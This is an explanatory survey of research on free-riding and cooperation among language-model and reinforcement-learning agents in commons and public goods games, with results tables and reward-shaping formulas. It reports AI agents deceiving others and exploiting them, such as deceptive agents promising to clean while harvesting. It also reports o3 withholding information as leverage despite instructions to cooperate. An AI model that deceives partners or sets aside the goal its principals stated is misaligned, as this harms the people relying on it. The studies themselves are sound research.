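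In a separate experiment, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a free-rider joined them, with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the welfare of others. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%, and the average catch fell from 66 tons to 35. In some runs, the newcomer reduced its catch after the others talked to it.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) reproduced the basic results a year later in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, running the fishery three times per model. Again, the fishery survived all 12 months with GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo but collapsed within two with GPT-3.5 and the Llama and Mistral models. Of the models they added, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded and GPT-4o-mini failed in the first month, when each of the five agents took 20 tons.

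Curvo and colleagues also tested a reversed version of the game, in which five housemates had to remove rubbish before it made their home unlivable. The rules had the same mathematical structure as the fishery's. Of the 11 models that played both versions, three sustained the fishery in every run, but eight kept the house habitable. Some groups discussed a rota for the house, which no group did for the fishery. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models, like people, try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Whatever the explanation, a model's result in one GovSim scenario is weak evidence of a general tendency to cooperate or free-ride.

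Newer models do better, but they still fail often. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a harsher fishery where each agent needs 7 tons a month and drops out once it can't cover a shortfall from its savings. A full lake can supply 50 tons a month, well above the 35 that the group needs, but the fishery lasted the year in only 72.5% of the 40 runs. Everyone avoided starvation in only 52.5% of runs, which rose to 75% when the agents could pass their own laws. When the lake's capacity gradually fell to 65 tons, and the year's supply only just covered the group's needs, the fishery lasted in 20% of runs and nobody starved in 5%.

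### What discussion adds

Piatti and colleagues repeated the game without the monthly discussion, using the four models that had survived most often, and overuse rose by 22%. In the original games, the agents had used discussion mainly to agree on a catch limit, not to threaten those who exceeded it. More than half of their remarks were attempts to persuade or reach agreement, and most discussions ended with a limit at or below the sustainable level. Only about 1% of the remarks fell into a category that covered excuses and punishment.

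Discussion can't help a group that empties the lake before its first conversation. Curvo and colleagues tested groups that mixed strong and weak models. In groups of four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini, the weaker model overfished in the first month but cut its catch after the others objected, and the lake lasted the year in every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, the lake lasted the year in one run out of three. With three or four, it collapsed almost immediately because too little was left after the first harvest.

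*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) removed all communication from GovSim and ran it with five copies of Qwen3.5-35B. The fishery lasted 5.6 months on average, the pasture 2.6 and the river 1.4. Prompting each agent to infer the intentions behind the others' actions reduced the fishery's survival to 3.5 months. Yuan and colleagues explain that an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. But this explanation is incomplete, because two other methods of predicting what the other agents would do extended the fishery's survival to 7.6 and 9.7 months.

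### What if everyone did the same?

Moral philosophers have long proposed testing an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it, which is called universalization. Piatti and colleagues applied this idea by adding a sentence to each agent's memory warning that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. Groups survived four months longer on average, and each agent caught 29 more tons.

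In the reproduction, the same sentence extended the survival of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 from one month to 12, and that of Llama-3-8B from two months to 12. It had no effect on two Llama-2 models. The sentence also gives the agents the sustainable catch, which many of them had been unable to work out, so the experiments don't show whether the moral question helped or only the number did.

Yuan and colleagues got a similar improvement without that hint. Their prompt had each agent work out from the shared situation whether the resource was contested and how the group should divide it, and then take its own share. The agents still could not communicate, but the fishery lasted 11.9 months on average, the pasture 8.6 and the river 10.1. Because the agents were copies of one model, they tended to choose the same division independently.

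Bharadwaj and colleagues designed a learning algorithm, Kant-Q, that learns which catch would be best if every agent chose it. An ordinary learner estimates which catch is best for itself given what the others are doing. A Kant-Q learner updates its estimates only after rounds in which all agents happened to choose the same catch. In groups of five and of 200, each agent learned to take 10 tons from a full lake and caught 120 tons over the year.

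The method requires the agents to share a random seed during training so that they all try the same catch at the same time. When they explored independently, their choices seldom matched, and the lake lasted 5.4 months with five agents and one month with 200. Every agent also has to use the algorithm, because a Kant-Q agent neither notices nor punishes a defector. Like the division method, Kant-Q suits copies of a single system that face the same situation and doesn't protect against an outsider who free-rides.

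### When one member lies

Communication may have very different effects when all the agents are honest than when one is a free-rider. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) compares the two cases in a four-player game modelled on Cleanup. In each of 30 rounds, every agent either harvests or cleans. The harvesters divide that round's apples equally, and the cleaners get none. Pollution grows by 8 units a round and each cleaner removes 4, so two cleaners hold it steady. The harvest shrinks once pollution exceeds 15 units and reaches zero when pollution hits 100. Each choice has a 10% chance of being reversed, so agents can't be sure whether another agent's failure to clean was deliberate.

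Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested groups of four agents, all copies of the small model Gemma-3-12B given one of three sets of instructions. Neutral agents were told to maximise their own payoff, benevolent agents to avoid deceiving or exploiting others, and deceptive agents to mislead others for gain. There were ten group compositions: four agents of one type, three of one type with one of another, and an even split between benevolent and deceptive agents. Every group played both without communication and with each agent sending a short public message per round. Because the deceptive agents were following instructions, the experiment measures how well a group withstands a free-rider and doesn't show how readily a model would become one.

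| Group | Newcomer's payoff per round, silent | With messages | Each other member's payoff, silent | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 deceptive, 3 benevolent | 3.76 | 7.13 | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| 1 deceptive, 3 neutral | 3.92 | 7.87 | 2.03 | 1.21 |
| 1 neutral, 3 benevolent | 4.03 | 1.50 | 1.72 | 2.39 |
| 1 benevolent, 3 neutral | 2.03 | 2.17 | 2.45 | 2.07 |

Allowing messages nearly doubled the income of a lone deceiver among three benevolent agents and reduced each benevolent agent's income by about a third. Deceivers had promised to clean in 43.1% of the rounds in which they harvested. The benevolent agents cleaned in 71–78% of rounds with messages, up from 62–63% without. Three agents cleaning at the lower rate provide, on average, slightly fewer than the two cleaners needed per round, and at the higher rate slightly more. The group's total payoff therefore rose, but the deceiver gained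 more than the total increase.

In a two-player prisoner's dilemma with the same model, deceivers did not profit in this way. As in the pool game, withholding cooperation in retaliation harms only the culprit when there are two players, but it harms the whole group when there are more.

Even in the two mixed groups without a deceiver, total payoffs fell by 6% and 11% when the agents could exchange messages, because they cleaned more than necessary and left apples unpicked.

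## Do more capable language models free-ride more?

In the lake simulation, groups of stronger models usually kept the fish stock going for longer. But in two 2025 studies of public goods games, reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, mostly contributed less than conventional ones. Later experiments don't support a general rule that more capable models free-ride either more or less. Greater ability seems to help a model find the choice that serves its goal, so whether it free-rides depends largely on the goal it takes from its prompt and training.

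### A choice between two groups

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted their game from Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach's 2006 experiment with human players. Seven copies of one model play 15 rounds. Each round, every agent joins one of two groups and decides how many of its 20 tokens to put into that group's pool. The pool is multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among the group's members. In one of the groups, members then see what the others gave and can spend up to 20 more tokens on sanctions, which can be rewards or punishments. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment takes away 3.

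Sanctions can make contributing worthwhile. If all seven agents join the sanctioning group, one that keeps its 20 tokens gains about 15.4 tokens, but loses 18 if each of the other six spends one token to punish it. But punishers pay with their own tokens, and a selfish agent would rather leave the punishing to others.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues counted a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer as free-riding.

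| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group | Free-rode | Pattern over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | Increasingly cooperative |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | Increasingly cooperative |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | Increasingly cooperative |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | Increasingly cooperative |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | Unstable |
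| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | No change |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | No change |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | Unstable |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | Increasingly defecting |

The four conventional models, at the top of the table, reached high contributions and sustained them. Agents running o1-mini left the sanctioning group as their contributions fell towards zero. At low and medium effort, o3-mini gave roughly 10 tokens each round, whatever the others did. The two unstable models swung between cooperating and withholding contributions, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run of each, compared with five for the rest.

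Earnings are a poor guide to free-riding in this game. An agent ends a round with 40 tokens if nobody contributes or sanctions anyone. At high reasoning effort, o3-mini agents contributed enough to end with about 47.5 tokens each without sanctions, but they ended with 37. The loss must come from punishment, because each punishment token destroys four tokens, while rewards only move tokens between members.

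Every agent also had to explain its decisions, and GPT-4o sorted the explanations into 15 types. When the agents explained their contributions, 91.5% of the increasingly cooperative models' explanations favored cooperation, compared with 28.1% of o1-mini's. Nash equilibrium or similar reasoning appeared in 35.9% of o1-mini's explanations and 3.6% of the cooperative models'. Open appeals to free-riding appeared in 28.3% of o1-mini's and 0.1% of the cooperative models'.

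The cooperative models still considered their own earnings, though, and mentioned maximising payoffs in 84.5% of their explanations. In one round, Llama-3.3-70B wrote that contributing everything would raise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". Contributing raises the giver's own payoff only if the others respond, because each token returns just 0.229 to its giver in a group of seven. The others may well have responded, since every model gave out more rewards than punishments, unlike the people in the 2006 experiment. Llama's contributions are therefore compatible with both self-interest and generosity.

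### How much of the gap is due to reasoning?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that better reasoning doesn't necessarily bring cooperation, and may impair it. Their results support the first claim better than the second. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and the experiment didn't include a non-reasoning version of any of them. Three of the five entries are o3-mini at different levels of reasoning effort, and its average contribution rose with effort, from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens. At medium effort, it never free-rode. The models date from 2024 and January 2025, and o1-mini is a small one, so its poor showing is weak evidence about the most capable models even of that time.

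The design also removed one of the usual reasons to cooperate, reciprocity with a particular partner. The agents' labels changed every round, so no agent could tell which of the others had withheld tokens before. Agents could still respond to the group's past behaviour as a whole.

The prompts stated no goal, but they showed each agent its total earnings and a record of past rounds that included its rank, which may have suggested a contest. Before any sanctions, a free-rider always outranks the contributors in its group, so an agent trying to rank highly has a reason to withhold contributions even when this makes everyone poorer.

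Further tests with Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini, most of them single runs, showed the same contrast between the two. Oddly, o1-mini contributed less when the return on contributing was higher. Its average contribution fell from 5.4 tokens to 1.4 when the multiplier rose from 1.6 to 2.5. When the prompt described the game as a community project, o1-mini's rate of free-riding dropped from 69% to 46%. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports a more intuitive response in a three-player game, where models cooperated more when the multiplier was higher. Their cooperation declined over ten rounds, often more steeply in the early rounds if the prompt was in Vietnamese instead of English.

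*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) made a cleaner comparison, between reasoning and conventional models from the same developer. In each of 100 trials per model, the model played a single round in a group of four. It could keep 100 points or give them all to a pool, which was doubled and split equally among the members, so each point given returned 0.5 points to the giver.

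| Model pair | Contributed without reasoning | Contributed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 99% | 93% |

They also kept the model the same and changed only how long it reasoned. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time when it answered directly, but 33% of the time when it first had to write out 15 steps of reasoning. Asking it to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect. This is good evidence that reasoning can reduce cooperation in a given model, although the Claude result shows that it doesn't always do so.

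In a repeated version, fixed groups of four played ten rounds, and after each round every model was told how many of the others had contributed. Groups of GPT-4o cooperated almost all the time, and groups of o1 about 20% of the time. When two copies of each played together, o1 contributed more than in all-o1 groups, GPT-4o contributed less than in all-GPT-4o groups, and the group's cooperation rate ended below 50%. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on it, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall.

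### The goal behind the choice

Li and Shirado's prompt didn't specify a goal either, so the model had to supply its own. One plausible explanation for their results is that a quick answer reflects a trained habit of being considerate, whereas longer reasoning tends towards the textbook reading of the game, in which each player maximises its own points. One of GPT-4o's chains of reasoning supports this explanation, as its last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest".

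If the goal explains the gap between the two kinds of model, stating it should shrink that gap. Tewolde and colleagues told their models to maximise their own points, and the recent models nearly always defected in single-round games, with or without reasoning. Even GPT-4o free-rode about 80% of the time in a public goods game with the same marginal return of 0.5 that Li and Shirado used.

This comparison isn't controlled, because Tewolde and colleagues also had GPT-4o reason step by step, which had sharply reduced its cooperation even without a stated goal. Gemini 3 Flash is more informative because it defected when it gave no reasoning. But it is also newer, and Tewolde and colleagues suggest that developers may now train even their non-reasoning models on text that reasoning models produced. An experiment that varied both the goal and the amount of reasoning in one model would show how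 much each contributes.

*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) varied the goal given to pairs of models in a 20-round public goods game. The models were told to favour the common good, told to maximise their own points, or given only the rules. In a version where the models gave no reasons, GPT-4o's contributions against Claude Sonnet 4 held steady or rose when it had a collective goal or no goal, and fell when it had a selfish one. Falsely telling a model that it was playing against itself also changed its average contribution, by up to about 4 points out of 10.

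*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games and found that a model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation did. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Within a family, larger models often cooperated more. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and its larger models about 70%, while GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, far more than GPT-5 Nano. These gaps are approximate because the larger models faced only programmed opponents, whereas most of the smaller ones also played against one another.

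The models Affonso tested knew that each of these games would last ten rounds, but they treated the end very differently. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. A clever selfish player should behave in roughly this way if it can profit from a reputation for reciprocating, as in the 1982 model by Kreps and colleagues. Greater strategic skill can therefore make even a selfish agent more cooperative in a repeated game, at least until the end.

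*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) supports the idea that reasoning mainly makes models more sensitive to incentives. The reasoning models Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 responded more strongly to a partner's strategy than non-reasoning models did. Only the reasoning models cooperated every time in the harmony game, where cooperating is also better for the individual.

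### Why stronger models did better at the lake

Skill at calculation can have opposite effects in a pool game and at a fishery. In a single round of the pool game, a model that calculates correctly has reason to withhold its contribution. At the fishery, it often has reason to limit its catch. Most collapses there came from miscalculation, so the stronger models had an advantage that had little to do with generosity.

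Yuan and colleagues explicitly told their fishers to maximise their own long-run harvest. The goal stayed the same when the researchers added the prompt about dividing the catch, so the agents didn't have to become less selfish to stop ruining the lake.

### Help that costs nothing

A model may withhold help to avoid a loss to itself or for some other reason. To separate these explanations, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, studied agents that lose nothing by helping. Ten copies of a model work on tasks for 20 rounds, and each task requires four pieces of information, most of which other agents hold. An agent can ask for a piece, and the holder can send a copy. The instructions tell every agent to cooperate and to maximise the whole system's revenue.

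A simple program that asks for everything it needs, answers every request and submits finished tasks immediately completed 204 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many, Claude Sonnet 4 65%, o3-mini 50% and the more capable o3 only 17%. Across eight models, performance had almost no correlation with a public ranking of general ability, although eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

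Yadav and colleagues then automated one half of the exchange at a time. When a program answered all requests, o3 reached 95% of the ideal, so it could ask for information and submit its tasks. When a program made the requests and o3 answered them, it reached 15%. In 39% of its private notes, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, which may explain the low score. It called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote about doing either.

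o3 gained nothing by withholding, so ordinary self-interest can't explain this behaviour. It seems to have treated a joint task as a negotiation, despite the instructions. A model therefore won't necessarily pursue a group goal stated in its prompt. A bonus for each piece shared, worth a tenth as much as a completed task, raised o3's output from 34 tasks to about 100.

But unwillingness is only part of the explanation. Giving o3 a list of steps to follow, with no bonus, raised its output by 83%. In the original game, o3 submitted only 45% of the tasks for which it had every piece, which hurt it as much as the group. The automated test is hard to interpret for o3-mini, which answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game but reached only 17% of the ideal when a program made the requests. The program asked for every missing piece in every round, so some agents may have struggled with the number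 of messages.

The models in that study date from 2025. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), which covers newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, reports that more capable models often recognise a problem in the team but don't deal with it properly. The most common failure among frontier models was accepting a worse deal in a conflict, which is nearly the opposite of free-riding.

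### Paying before anything comes back

Some joint projects return nothing until the group has invested enough. *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games*, from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, tests two small language models in a game of this kind. Qwen2.5-7B, which the study treats as the better reasoner, drifted into free-riding, and its groups never invested enough for the project to pay off. Llama3-8B groups kept contributing and reached the point where it did. Mixed groups were more likely to reach that point than groups of Qwen alone.

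This is weak evidence about capability, because two models of similar size from different developers differ in many ways besides reasoning, and both are far behind current systems. The game also tests trust, not just selfishness. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) points out that the risk of collective failure can turn a dilemma into a coordination problem. The agents' doubts about each other probably played a part here, because cooperation rose much more when they exchanged exact numerical commitments than when they exchanged vague slogans.

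## Can changing what each agent values stop free-riding?

A designer who trains an agent chooses which number the training increases, and it doesn't have to be the agent's own tokens. Changing this number to produce different behaviour is called reward shaping. In the pool game, an agent that gives enough weight to the other six will contribute even in a single round and without any threat.

### Weighing the others' earnings

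The simplest design adds the other agents' earnings to an agent's reward, multiplied by a weight *w*:

reward of *i* = own payoff + *w* × (sum of the others' payoffs)

Putting a token in the pool leaves the giver about 0.771 tokens worse off and the six others about 1.371 tokens better off in total. An agent that values a token in another agent's hands at *w* of its own tokens does at least as well by contributing if *w* is at least 0.771 / 1.371, or 0.5625. It will then contribute regardless of what the others do.

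The repeated game also required a continuation probability of 0.5625, because both thresholds compare the same two amounts. An agent that stops contributing in the repeated game saves 0.771 per token in every round, but from the next round on it loses the 1.371 that the other six agents' tokens were bringing it, so a patient agent keeps contributing. An altruistic agent weighs the same 0.771 against the benefit its token gives the other six now, which is also 1.371 because the agents are all alike.

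Psychologists use the term social value orientation for a person's preferred division of rewards between self and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, built this into learning agents as a target rather than a simple weight. They expressed the division as an angle, the arctangent of the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. At 0° the agent gets everything, at 45° it gets as much as the others do on average, and at 90° it gets nothing. The agent is trained on

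own reward − *w* × |target angle − actual angle|

Each population had 30 agents, which played in random groups of five. The games were Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches and a patch dies when an agent eats the last apple in it.

| Target angles in the population | Group reward, HarvestPatch | Group reward, Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 | −10 |
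| All 45° (equal division) | 666 | 1 |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 564 |
| Varied, average 45° | 764 | 6 |
| Varied, average 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |

Aiming for equality achieved almost nothing in Cleanup. The pool game suggests that this may be because agents can be equal and poor. If all seven withhold, each has 20 tokens and the angle is 45°, which already meets the equality target. An agent that contributes alone ends with 4.6 tokens to the others' 24.6, which moves its angle to about 80°, far from that target. An agent with a target of 90° gets closer to it by contributing, whether or not the others do.

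The uniformly altruistic populations had a different problem, as most of the reward went to a small proportion of the agents. In Cleanup, the varied populations with an average of 75° earned more than three times as much as the uniformly altruistic ones. McKee and colleagues had chosen the weight *w* that worked best for uniformly altruistic populations, so the comparison should, if anything, have favoured them.

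### Guilt and envy

In 1999, the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model in which people dislike unequal outcomes, whether they are behind or ahead. If *x*ᵢ is the payoff of person *i* and *n* is the group size, that person's utility is

*x*ᵢ − α/(*n* − 1) × Σ max(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ, 0) − β/(*n* − 1) × Σ max(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ, 0)

where each sum runs over all the others. The weight α on being behind is a simple model of envy, and the weight β on being ahead is a simple model of guilt.

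Suppose the other six agents in the pool game contribute everything. An agent that withholds gains 15.4 tokens and finishes 20 tokens ahead of each of them. It does at least as well by contributing if 20β is at least 15.4, so β must be at least 0.771, which is 1 minus the marginal return.

Unlike the threshold for *w*, the threshold for β depends on what the others do. If one of the six withholds, a guilty agent that also withholds is ahead of only five others, so β has to be at least 0.926. With any envy, β must be higher still, because contributing would leave the agent behind the free-rider. If nobody else contributes, no amount of guilt is enough. Inequity aversion therefore adds an equilibrium in which everyone contributes but doesn't remove the one in which nobody does.

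Agents in a simulated world earn rewards at different times, so Hughes and colleagues compared running totals in which older apples gradually count for less. Their best results came with α = 5 and a guilt weight of β = 0.05. This guilt weight isn't comparable with 0.771, because each apple in the running total keeps adding to the penalty for many steps.

Guilt worked best in Cleanup, where two of the five guilty agents regularly cleaned large amounts of waste and the group earned far more than ordinary learners did. Cleaning quickly reduces an agent's guilt because it produces apples for the others. Guilt helped only a little in Harvest, where cooperating means leaving apples alone.

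Envy, by contrast, didn't help in Cleanup, because fining an idle agent doesn't directly make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, even one envious agent among five could make the group sustainable by fining those who took too much, though the fines destroyed a large part of the group's earnings.

### Paying agents for influence

These designs require each agent to know what the others earn. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) instead tried rewarding an agent for changing what other agents do, regardless of what those agents earn.

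To calculate agent *k*'s influence on agent *j*, the algorithm starts with the probabilities of *j*'s possible actions, given what *k* actually did. It then recalculates them for other actions *k* could have taken and averages the results, weighted by how likely *k* was to take each one. The influence is the gap between the two sets of probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are identical. Agent *k* is trained on a weighted sum of its ordinary reward and its influence on all the other agents.

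Groups with influence rewards earned significantly more than ordinary learners in both Cleanup and Harvest. In one Cleanup group, the influencer moved only when it was going after an apple, so other agents could tell from its movements whether there were apples beyond their own field of view. In a later version, each agent learned to predict the others' actions, so it needed no access to their rewards or policies.

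Influence rewards are only loosely connected to free-riding, however. In the pool game, an agent could earn an influence bonus by getting the others either to contribute or to withhold. An agent that contributed 20 tokens every round would earn no bonus, since the others could not be responding to a choice that never varied. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence may be uncooperative in some environments. Their results are better evidence that influence rewards help agents share information and coordinate than that these rewards remove the temptation to free-ride.

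### How much do agents have to share?

The payoff formula gives the threshold in a pool game, but simulated worlds have no such formula. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) instead estimated the threshold by training agents. Each agent keeps a share *s* of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. At *s* = 1 the agents are selfish, and at *s* = 1/*n* each of the *n* agents receives an equal part of the team's total. The threshold, called the self-interest level, is the largest *s* at which every agent still prefers to cooperate.

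In the pool game, the self-interest level equals the marginal return, so each of the seven agents can keep at most 22.9% of its reward and must give each of the others about 12.9%. This restates the earlier condition, because 12.9 is 0.5625 times 22.9.

With a multiplier of 1.6, members of a group of 70 could keep only 2.3% of their own rewards. If the marginal return stayed at 0.229, they could keep 22.9% in a group of any size. An earlier theoretical paper, *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023), likewise found that some dilemmas don't get harder to resolve as groups grow, while others require members to share almost all their rewards.

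Willis and colleagues started with selfish agents, training one alone and then adding others until there were seven. Commons Harvest remained productive with up to four agents but collapsed with five or more. The researchers then lowered *s* in steps, training the agents further each time, to see when the group would recover.

| Share of its own reward each agent kept | Group reward, Commons Harvest | Group reward, Clean Up |
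|---|---|---|
| 33% | 295 | 3,646 |
| 29% | 540 | 4,173 |
| 25% | 510 | 4,613 |
| 22% | 524 | 4,289 |

The estimated self-interest level is 29–33% for Commons Harvest and 25–29% for Clean Up. This means an agent has to value another's reward at about 0.33–0.4 of its own (the weight *w*) in Commons Harvest and 0.4–0.5 in Clean Up, so both games are somewhat easier to resolve than the seven-agent pool game. The estimates are rough, with five training runs each. The Clean Up estimate also depends on the statistical cut-off, because 29% would have passed at the usual significance level of 0.05, but the study used 0.1.

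Sharing rewards changed how the agents divided the work. In Clean Up, three selfish agents cleaned at the start, left once apples appeared, and returned only when the apples had stopped growing. After training with shared rewards, one agent cleaned full-time. It harvested nothing, so its only reward was its share from the apples the others picked.

A third game, Externality Mushrooms, was not a dilemma after all. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so even a selfish agent does better in the long run by eating a kind that also rewards the others. Agents trained from scratch with all five players did not learn this, but agents that had first practised with fewer players did. Making these practised agents share rewards slightly reduced the group's total reward.

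### Idle agents on a shared score

Rewarding every member with the team's total removes the conflict of interest, because a contributed token then adds 0.6 to each agent's reward. But when Willis and colleagues repeated the training without the gradual build-up, both groups did better at the self-interest level than with this team reward.

A human team can't pay every member the full value of the team's output. Bengt Holmström proved in 1982 that if nobody can observe individual effort and the members divide the whole output among themselves, no rule for dividing it makes the efficient level of effort an equilibrium. For example, a token in the pool game becomes 1.6 tokens, so an agent breaks even only if it receives at least 62.5% of what its token produces. The shares add up to 100%, so at most one agent can receive that much.

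Holmström's solution was to bring in an outsider who can keep part of the output. If the outsider takes the whole pool whenever it falls short of 224 tokens, an agent that withholds while the other six contribute ends with 20 tokens instead of 32, so it has a reason to contribute. But it is still an equilibrium for every agent to contribute nothing, and the outsider profits when some agents contribute and the pool falls short.

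A designer of learning agents doesn't face this limit. Training rewards are only numbers, so the designer can credit all seven agents with the full 224. Sharing rewards, as in Willis and colleagues' experiments, avoids the limit in another way. Members of Holmström's team can share only the output, but these agents share both the tokens they keep and those from the pool, so they divide the cost of contributing.

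With the conflict gone, the remaining problem is credit assignment, or working out whose actions produced a reward. An agent that contributes its 20 tokens raises the team's total by 12. If each of the other six contributes everything or nothing at random, their choices make the total vary with a standard deviation of 14.7, so the agent's own effect is easy to miss. With 99 others, the standard deviation is about 60, and the agent needs more than 16 times as many rounds to detect its effect equally well.

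In 2017, Peter Sunehag and colleagues described a related failure they called the lazy agent problem. Once one agent has learned something useful, a second agent's attempts to learn may get in the first agent's way and lower the shared reward. The second agent therefore learns to do very little.

McKee and colleagues describe an unusual variant in which an agent neglects its own harvest and does the group's work. It does this whoever else is in the group, so it has learned a fixed role instead of how to respond to others. Willis and colleagues explain the better results at the self-interest level by suggesting that agents may get a clearer signal about their own actions when they keep a larger share of their own rewards.

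Difference rewards, developed by David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, address the noise. Each agent's reward is the team's total minus what the total would have been if that agent had done nothing. In the pool game, contributing everything earns 12 and withholding everything earns 0, whatever the others do. The subtracted amount doesn't depend on the agent's own choice, so the best action is the same as with a team reward.

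Difference rewards can be hard to compute because they depend on what would have happened without the agent. In the pool game this takes one subtraction, but in Clean Up the designer would have to estimate how the river and the apples would have developed. Difference rewards may also do little to start cooperation there. At least two agents have to clean at once to reduce the pollution, so the first to try it alone would earn little credit.

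### A redesigned reward for language models

Stating a team goal in a language model's instructions may not be enough to stop free-riding, as Yadav and colleagues found with o3. *Everyone Contributes!* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a training method called MAC-SPGG.

Three models answer the same question in turn. Each sees either the previous answer or all earlier ones, and the last model's answer becomes the team's. The reward for agent *i* is

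−cost of *i*'s answer + (ρ/*n*) × *C* − *P* (only if *C* < *B*) + γ × (*c*ᵢ/*B*) × *C*

Here *C* is the quality of the final answer, *B* is the pass mark, *P* is the penalty for missing it, and *c*ᵢ is the quality of the agent's own answer. The constant ρ sets the size of the shared return, and γ sets the size of an individual bonus. Without the bonus, this is a public goods game with a threshold. The bonus gives each agent another reason to produce a good answer of its own.

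Liang and colleagues prove that under certain conditions there is exactly one subgame perfect equilibrium, in which every agent contributes and the team succeeds. But the first condition requires ρ/*n*, the agent's own share of the return, to exceed the cost of improving its answer, which already removes the social dilemma. In the seven-agent pool game, the multiplier would have to be above 7. With a pass mark of 1, any positive bonus then satisfies the condition on γ.

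The theorem also assumes that a language model always contributes something, because it always produces some answer. The 2025 preprint of *Everyone Contributes!* (Liang, Qu and colleagues) acknowledges that the result depends partly on this. Its proof concludes that every agent contributes the maximum, but in its numerical example, where contributions range from 0 to 1, the first of three agents contributes only 0.267.

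The tests used three small models, SmolLM2-1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. Training adjusted a separate policy that guides how each model answers. When each model saw only the previous answer, the team solved 93% of school mathematics problems with MAC-SPGG and 79% without it. On a test of general knowledge, the team scored 78% with MAC-SPGG and 72% without it. Qwen3-8B alone, given a few worked examples, solved 92% of the mathematics problems.

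This is reasonable evidence that the method makes such a team more accurate, but weak evidence about free-riding. The tests measured the quality of the answers, not whether any model had been holding back effort. A better final answer could also come from better coordination or from more suitable settings for each model.

### Who would choose an unselfish agent?

The main objection to reward shaping is that selfish agents can exploit shaped ones. Suppose six agents in the pool game give the others' earnings a weight of 0.6 and the seventh is selfish. The six contribute every round and get 27.4 tokens each, while the seventh gets 47.4. Agents with a guilt weight of 0.8 would stop contributing, since one free-rider raises the weight needed to sustain contributions to 0.926. But if they all stop, everyone is back to 20 tokens. Hughes and colleagues found that guilty agents are quite exploitable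 and cooperated only when the whole group was guilty.

A company that owns all seven agents can give them all the same reward, because it doesn't matter to the company which agent earns the most. If the agents have seven different owners, each owner gains 15.4 tokens a round by using a selfish agent instead of an altruistic one, whatever the other owners do. The owners then face the social dilemma instead of the agents. Willis and colleagues raised this objection in 2023, noting that it may not be rational for independent, self-interested agents to adopt altruistic motives.

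One proposal is for agents to commit voluntarily to exchanging part of their actual rewards instead. If all seven join and share enough, each gets 32 tokens instead of 20. But an agent would get 47.4 tokens if it stayed out while the other six joined, because those six could share among themselves and would still have a reason to contribute.

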